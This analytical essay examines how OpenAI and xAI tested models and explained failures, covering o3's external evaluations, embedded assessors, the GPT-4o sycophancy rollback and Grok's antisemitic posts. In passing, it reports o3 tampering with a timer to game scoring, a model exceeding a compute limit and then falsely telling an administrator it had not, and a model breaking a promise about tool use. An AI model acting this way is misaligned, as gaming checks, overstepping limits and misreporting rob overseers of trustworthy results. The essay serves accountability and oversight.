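Automation helps most with the first two rows. If a computer can run a test overnight, a company doesn't need six months for it and has little excuse for skipping it on the final version.

A short window does more harm in the other rows. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to test their own biological scenarios on a model that never refused. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Such a panel could not finish its work in an afternoon, however much computing power was available.

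Automatic scores can also be wrong in ways that only a careful tester notices. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to make software run faster. OpenAI's o3 card reports that the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. If METR had relied on the scores alone, it would have counted these attempts as excellent work. Across all its tasks, METR saw o3 try to cheat in this way about 1% of the time.

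Some failures appear only after a model has worked for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for lengthy tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The tests missed them because nobody had designed them to find these problems, not because they ran too slowly. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions.

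The automation defence is better now than it was in April 2025, because AI agents can do far more of the work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. The hardest part of a safety test is often deciding what to look for, which is closer to planning than to running experiments.

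A company that uses this defence can make it checkable by listing which tests it automated, which it dropped and how long the rest took.

### What outside testers had for o1 and o3

For o3, OpenAI named more outside testers than it had for many earlier launches. METR tested how well the model worked on its own, Apollo Research tested it for deception, and the security firm Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability. The US and UK government institutes also had early access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI repeated that outside assessors had received the final launch candidates, although METR had evaluated only earlier checkpoints.

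TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps. METR expected that more effort could produce higher scores. It also wrote that testing capabilities before launch was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

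METR found that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. That was better than any other public model had done and ahead of METR's projections. METR didn't think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk, but it could not rule out from reading the model's outputs that o3 had hidden some of its abilities.

OpenAI does not say in the card how long Apollo or Pattern Labs had access. In one test described there, Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits for an urgent job and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool, then used it. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms without proper monitoring.

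Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Readers can't tell whether the firm had time to help the model get past its mistakes on the hard challenges.

The card contains no results from the two governments. They had, however, published their findings on o1 in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from NIST, the standards agency that housed the US institute. The document came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after o1's launch, but the institutes had given OpenAI their findings before the launch, so OpenAI could have acted on them, which is the main purpose of pre-launch testing.

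The two institutes tested o1 separately during what they called a "limited period" of access. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. On the UK institute's software engineering tests, o1 scored 50% and the best older model scored 67%.

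The gap in the American hacking test was only four challenges, and the institutes cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Overall, they found that o1 performed roughly as well as the older models, though it was somewhat better at challenges involving cryptography.

The version they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They still warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. METR had only ten days with an early version of o1 and could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

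A company could truthfully write "government experts tested o1 before launch", but that would not mean the experts had approved the released version. They tested a different version and gave no verdict on whether OpenAI should launch the model.

### What "tested by third parties" can mean

In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI described several ways it uses outsiders. Some run their own tests on the model. Others review the company's methods without repeating the experiments, as they did for gpt-oss. Specialists may try the model on problems in their field and fill in a survey. A company could call any of these third-party testing, though a reviewer may never use the model.

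Assessors' access also varies. By default, OpenAI gives them the models and information it plans to make public. When it considers deeper access necessary, it provides internal results, the model's written reasoning or versions with fewer safeguards. It let some testers of GPT-5's hacking and biology abilities use the model both with and without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

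A company may also control what its testers publish. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with testers, which is more than most companies have done. The contracts require testers to get written approval before publishing their work, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of any version or snapshot OpenAI has not released. Under that wording, a tester who finds something alarming in an early checkpoint may need permission to publish it, even after the finished model is on sale.

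OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published their own reports after this review. This is evidence that the company does not use its approval simply to silence testers. But readers cannot see what testers cut from their reports or which reports they never wrote.

OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. Payment is not a good reason to dismiss a test, since skilled work costs money and few other organizations would fund it. Still, a tester who hopes for another contract has some reason to soften criticism, so it's worth checking whether the tester accepted payment.

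### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

By autumn 2026, some testers were asking for much more than early access to a finished model. In July, OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

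Tests of the final version are still necessary because customers need to know how the released model behaves. A regulator or someone living near the company's servers may care more about what happens in training, which requires different evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that staff from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

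METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose this and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not know if the company had written the report. They still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

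OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

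OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the stronger argument. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI may still keep the promise if the pilots lead to broader access.

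The terms differ even within the programme. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. The table compares both arrangements with others.

| Testers | Time | What they could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, o1 | A "limited period" | A version that had trouble using tools | Their own report, after the launch |
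| METR, o3 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints and some of OpenAI's results | Its own report, which OpenAI also summarised |
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
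| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Results on released models only |

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce must leave internal-only models out of its public report, though the independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version. Transluce is not taking payment, and will disclose which of its requests for access OpenAI turned down.

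OpenAI had already published its principles for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but it means that the lack of a public warning on launch day is not evidence that the assessors found nothing.

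These assessments also differ from pre-deployment tests of a product, because OpenAI's first round concentrates on models during training and internal use. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. If OpenAI mentions its embedded assessors in a launch post next year, readers should ask whether any of them examined the model on sale. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

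### The rollout that OpenAI halted in September 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns about whether it stayed within its task and authorisation, and how it reported back to users. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British researchers on 29 September.

Most of them welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, was glad a company was willing to stop a release when safety tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend on a voluntary process alone.

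The halt is good evidence that OpenAI's tests are not only for show. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look cautious could do so for less money. For GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI planned to respond to an alarming result by launching an earlier version.

The halt is weaker evidence about how thorough the testing was, because a short test can catch an obvious fault and the halt doesn't show what the same tests would have missed. Barez said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and Baronchelli noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the results of the failed tests and the standard OpenAI applied, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell just short of that standard or far short of it, or whether an earlier model would have failed too.

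## What OpenAI said after the GPT-4o sycophancy update

When a fault gets past a company's tests, the public can learn more about those tests from the company's explanation than from its launch announcement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI then gave two explanations, and mentioned only in the second that some of its own testers had had doubts before the launch.

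### What an account of a failure should contain

1. What happened and when, with dates for the launch, the first signs of trouble and the fix.
2. The cause, and how sure the company is of it.
3. What tests showed before the launch, and which relevant tests the company did not have.
4. Who raised doubts, and how specific they were.
5. Why the release went ahead anyway.
6. What will change, in terms that outsiders can check later.

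Most of this list follows the headings of OpenAI's second post. The third, fourth and fifth items matter most for judging a claim about testing, because the right remedy depends on them. A company that never looked for a problem needs a new test, but a new test may not help if staff noticed the problem and managers launched anyway, since managers could ignore its results too.

A company also has the most reason to leave out the fourth and fifth items. Admitting that it ignored a warning is more embarrassing than reporting a problem it didn't foresee, and plaintiffs can quote the admission in court. The account can name a team or a role instead of individuals.

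### The update, day by day

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company was sharing no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

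Users complained right away. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

In a more worrying case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. People often wrote such prompts to test the model, so the examples show that it could give these answers but not how often it did. OpenAI did not report a rate in either of its posts.

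OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest fix available but a limited one. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's answers less than post-training does.

OpenAI started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The faulty version had been public for up to five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

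### The cause that OpenAI gave

For this update OpenAI combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

One change was a new reward signal (one of the scores that guide post-training) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

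This can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the thumbs signal counts for more than 37.5%.

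OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish the actual weights of its reward signals. It also thought that memory could worsen sycophancy in some conversations, but had no evidence of a general effect. The main explanation is plausible, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached much the same conclusion. A stronger test would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and publish how sycophantic each version was, but neither post contains this comparison.

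### The first post and the second

OpenAI published the first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and the longer one on 2 May.

| What readers need | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and when | "Last week's" update was too flattering | Release, prompt change and rollback, dated by day |
| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Combined changes weakened the primary reward signal |
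| Tests before launch | Nothing | Offline tests and user trials looked good; no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Doubts | Nothing | Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off |
| Why it went ahead | Nothing | Users in the trial had liked it |
| What will change | Training, evaluations, early user feedback and a choice of personalities | Behaviour problems can stop a launch; sycophancy tests; fuller notices |

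In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all. The company was still completing the rollback that day, so it can be excused for not knowing the full cause. But lack of time doesn't explain the three blanks in the middle of the table, because the people who decided to launch the update had already weighed the testers' doubts.

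OpenAI's second post showed that the company had some warning of the problem before launch. From the first post alone, readers would have taken the episode for a training mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The automated tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. The only evidence against the update was the impressions of expert testers. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, a decision it described in the second post as "the wrong call".

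OpenAI also admitted that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, but no launch test to check whether the model followed the rule.

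OpenAI also described the harm differently in the two posts. In the first, it wrote that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable and cause distress. In the second, it treated them as a possible safety problem because the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

This account is unusually candid, and OpenAI published it within a week of the launch. But the company did not disclose how many users took part in the trial, how strongly they preferred the new version, or how many testers had doubts. It also did not say who made the decision, even by role.

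### What users were told at the time

In its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April, OpenAI said that the update improved how GPT-4o saved memories and solved problems in science and mathematics. It also said that "subtle changes" made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The entry did not mention the new reward signal, the testers' doubts or any known limitations.

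In the second post, OpenAI conceded that the notes had lacked detail. It also wrote that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it had expected the effects to be subtle. That seems to conflict with Altman's post on X, which announced a better personality on the day the release finished. OpenAI may have meant only that it published no blog post.

A release note doesn't need to describe the training method, but OpenAI told users that the changes made GPT-4o feel more intuitive even though some of the people it employed to judge how the model felt had thought something was off.

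### What the New York Times added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their November 2025 article supports the main points of OpenAI's second post and goes further on four matters.

Staff gave a specific warning about the new version, which they called HH. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

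Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion did not count as part of the formal testing. But OpenAI's post suggests a vague unease, while the newspaper describes a team that had correctly identified the fault. The article says the channel existed before the launch but doesn't give a date. The messages would show how clear the warning was. If the newspaper is right, the team was worried about a trait that the release notes presented as an improvement, since a "more proactive" chatbot keeps the conversation going.

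The article also explains what OpenAI meant by a successful user trial. Four employees said that people who had HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI had listed usage patterns among the things its trials measure, but when it explained this launch, it wrote only that users seemed to like the model. The difference matters because flattery can bring people back without helping them. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

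Third, the version that OpenAI restored, a late March update known internally as GG, had problems too. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the article, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In both posts OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. It probably was more balanced than HH, but readers could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

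Finally, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was a matter of priorities, because the problem was well known and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for less than a week, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, including GG. The lawsuits over GPT-4o also mainly concern its original launch in 2024 rather than HH.

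### Whether behaviour problems can now stop a launch

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as formal reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (A/B tests are the trials with a small number of users.) It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

OpenAI introduced the tests with GPT-5 in August 2025. It gave each model a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations and scored how sycophantic the answers were. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

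OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to score well with the grader as well as to flatter less. The trials with users offer some reassurance. The results also support the newspaper's account of GG, because the comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had kept updating after the rollback, and it was still almost three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The card gives no score at which OpenAI would have held GPT-5 back.

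OpenAI took longer to publish tests for the related problem of emotional reliance. They first appeared in October 2025, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), along with tests of how the model answers people who show signs of delusions or mania. OpenAI ran the tests on an updated default model and, retrospectively, on the August version.

| Share of answers that kept to OpenAI's rules | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
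|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 51% | 98% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27% | 93% |

These tests use deliberately hard cases, so the August scores do not show how ChatGPT behaved in ordinary use. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it could measure a danger it had named in May. It said in the original GPT-5 card that this work was unfinished, and in the addendum it labelled the two August scores as retrospective, so readers can tell that they did not come from pre-deployment testing.

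By March 2026 OpenAI was trying out a better offline test. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final answer to each. An automated system then labelled the results. This could reveal changes in everyday behaviour that a set of difficult questions would miss, although it tests only one answer per conversation.

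An August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models is the hardest case for OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a statistically significant decline on a self-harm test, in which simulated users try to get the model to give harmful answers over a long conversation. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad answers during trials with real users. It launched the update and said it would keep monitoring and look into why the two results differed.

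This resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also had a worrying sign before launch and a reassuring trial. This time, however, OpenAI published the bad result on launch day and used its trial to check for harmful answers as well as popularity. The self-harm test was also deliberately difficult, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more harm in practice.

However, a trial offers limited reassurance when a problem is rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few to detect a modest change. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial or say how large a decline would have stopped the launch. Its promise cannot have meant that any decline would stop a launch, but without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI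 kept the promise in this case.

The rollout that OpenAI halted in September 2026 is better evidence, because the company's concerns were about behaviour and it acted before most users had the model. OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that could block even its own staff from using a model. It introduced them after its models attacked Hugging Face, so the May 2025 promise may not have been the reason.

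Both examples concern models that carry out tasks, where the danger is an unauthorised action. It is less certain that OpenAI would stop a chatbot that was merely flattering. Neither the August 2026 card nor the model safety chapter of the Astra card has a section on sycophancy, though the Astra chapter does cover emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test privately, but a promise to test is much easier to check when the company publishes the score in every card.

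The commercial pressure that favoured HH has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later the Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér*, from PCWPlus, described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

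### Whether users get better notice of updates

OpenAI promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations even for small updates. It has kept the first promise fairly well. Later entries in its *Model Release Notes* cover changes that it might once have made without announcing them. In January 2026 it announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, and in March it told users it was cutting teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" from GPT-5.3 Instant.

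OpenAI's update notes mostly leave out limitations. OpenAI did warn of odd changes in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements when it updated ChatGPT's voice feature in June 2025. But its 2026 notes on changes to tone and personality list only improvements, even though the problem in April 2025 was a change in personality.

When OpenAI withdrew another update in June 2025, it explained in one sentence that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, less than a week old, because automated monitoring had detected more "content flags". It didn't say what kind of content was involved, what had caused the increase or whether any test before launch had shown signs of it. Quick detection is welcome, but the explanation lacks most of the kind of detail OpenAI gave in its own post the month before.

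OpenAI has also sometimes announced changes late. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering on two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the reasoning time on a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful answers. The release notes first mention either change in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting after 25 days.

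## What xAI said after Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI had to explain two failures of its Grok chatbot in 2025, one in May and a much worse one in July. Both involved the public bot on X, the social network that xAI owns, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. After the July failure the company apologised, published the instructions it blamed and gave precise times. But it did not disclose whether anyone had tested the change that caused the trouble.

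### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. These included a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants, according to the news report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported that an employee had made the change at around 3:15 a.m. and that it had skipped the normal code review. xAI said the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

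The company gave the same explanation for another Grok reply that month that cast doubt on whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. VentureBeat describes an earlier case, in which Grok's prompt included an instruction to avoid sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI also blamed an employee for that instruction.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to monitor the bot around the clock. Outsiders could therefore compare its next explanation with a public record.

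### What happened in July

| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI adds new lines on the media and "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | xAI updates the code that feeds the bot |
| 8 July, morning | Staff notice the bad replies |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI turns the bot off |
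| 9 July, evening | xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI publishes its apology and explanation |

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. It also described how to break into one user's house and rape him, according to Jewish Insider. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok and that its text replies seemed to stop on Tuesday afternoon, which fits the time xAI later gave.

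Three days later, xAI said in a statement, "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

When someone tags @grok, software collects the post and the conversation around it, adds xAI's instructions and passes everything to the language model. xAI said an update to this software had accidentally added "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones it no longer intended to use. The update was active for about 16 hours. *groks instructies*, a page on a third-party website, reproduces the dozen or so instructions.

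xAI tested which instructions mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which meant writing more hate in a thread full of hateful posts.

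This mechanism is believable, and xAI published the exact wording of the faulty instruction, which few companies do. But it gave no figures from its experiments, so readers can't tell how often Grok produced such replies with and without the three lines. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and an instruction to match users' tone explains those less well.

### How the explanation fits the published prompts

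One of the old instructions told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media. The prompts xAI released in May contained the same wording, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. This supports xAI's claim that the update had revived old text.

However, Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct did not appear in the published history. xAI may have removed the line before it began publishing prompts, or may have used it in a prompt it never published. In either case, someone who checked GitHub on 8 July could not have learned what instructions xAI was giving the bot. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

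xAI also left a deliberate change out of its explanation. By 6 July the published prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Before xAI's statement came out, Willison had guessed that these lines were the cause. A New York Times analysis, summarised in The Decoder, found that xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of its questions by 11 July, so the published prompts clearly could change what the bot wrote.

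xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line late on 8 July, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*, and restored it within days. The company may have suspected the line, then concluded from its experiments that it wasn't the cause. If so, it should have said this in the statement, because many people had already noticed the line.

The worst posts appeared while the faulty code update was active, which supports xAI's account of them. But the update went live late on Monday, so it can't have caused the antisemitic answers that VentureBeat says began over the preceding 4 July holiday, including claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* also reports that antisemitic material came to light that weekend.

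### Whether anyone tested or approved the change

xAI described its usual tests in some detail. It first tests a new language model on its own, then connects the model to the bot and tests the two together. The second stage includes red teaming and checks of how the prompt and tools work with the kinds of people who use X. xAI wrote that it follows standard procedures for evaluation before it releases changes to the bot.

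xAI did not say whether the 7 July update had gone through these procedures. Either the tests missed a serious fault that users found within hours, or the update did not go through them and the description of the usual tests is irrelevant to it. Perhaps the engineers thought they were making a routine software change that would not affect Grok's instructions. A simple automatic check could have caught the mistake by comparing the full text sent to the model with the approved prompt. xAI did not say whether it had such a check.

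xAI also did not say who had approved the update. In May it had promised that nobody would be able to change the prompt without review. But the July update changed the instructions through the surrounding code, and a review that covered only the prompt would have missed that.

xAI's response was also slow for a company that had promised constant monitoring. Staff noticed the replies in the morning and turned the bot off at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. In one hour, Grok repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

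xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and tested it again on simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. Rerunning the actual failures is a sensible test, although it mainly guards against the same failure. The company also promised more monitoring and new "pre-release processes", but gave no details that outsiders could check later.

In August, xAI had another chance to fill these gaps when Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, answered a letter from members of the House of Representatives. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the reply, Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Taken literally, that means xAI evaluated the faulty update and approved it. Lim probably meant to describe the normal process, but the lawmakers needed to know what had happened on 7 July.

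### Whether the language model was at fault

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Lim added that the company had not altered the model's parameters, its training data or its fine-tuning, and that other services using the model were unaffected.

That is a reasonable account of what changed. The same model was running before the update, and the failure got much worse after xAI added the instructions. If only the instructions changed, they were the immediate cause.

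xAI's explanation is weaker on why the result was so extreme. None of the instructions that xAI blamed mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. A model with better safety training might have responded to them with blunt jokes and still refused to praise a genocide. The developer Ian Bicking similarly argued, in a comment that Willison quotes, that a small change to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking did not report testing this, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had found "concerning" bias in models from Meta and Google earlier that year. But Willison agreed that the behaviour pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI, even if the prompt had unlocked it.

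The computer scientist Talia Ringer told AP (2025) that a fix would probably require retraining the model. Comments by Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, are also hard to reconcile with the company's defence. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, within a day of the official explanation, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. He was complaining about left-wing answers as well as "mechahitler", so the post was not only about the 8 July failure, but it shows that he saw the model as part of the problem.

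xAI could have gone a long way towards settling the matter by running the same instructions and threads on several models, including its competitors', and publishing how often each one produced hateful replies. If they had all failed, its defence would be much stronger.

Even if the defence is right, it rebuts only a claim about the model. People on X use the model together with its prompt, the surrounding code, the search tools and any filters, and a failure in any of these can expose them to the same words. xAI accepts this in its description of testing, which includes tests of the whole bot. Its later model card for Grok 4 also shows that much of the model's good behaviour depended on the system prompt, so the prompt is one of the safeguards and a fault in it is a safety failure.

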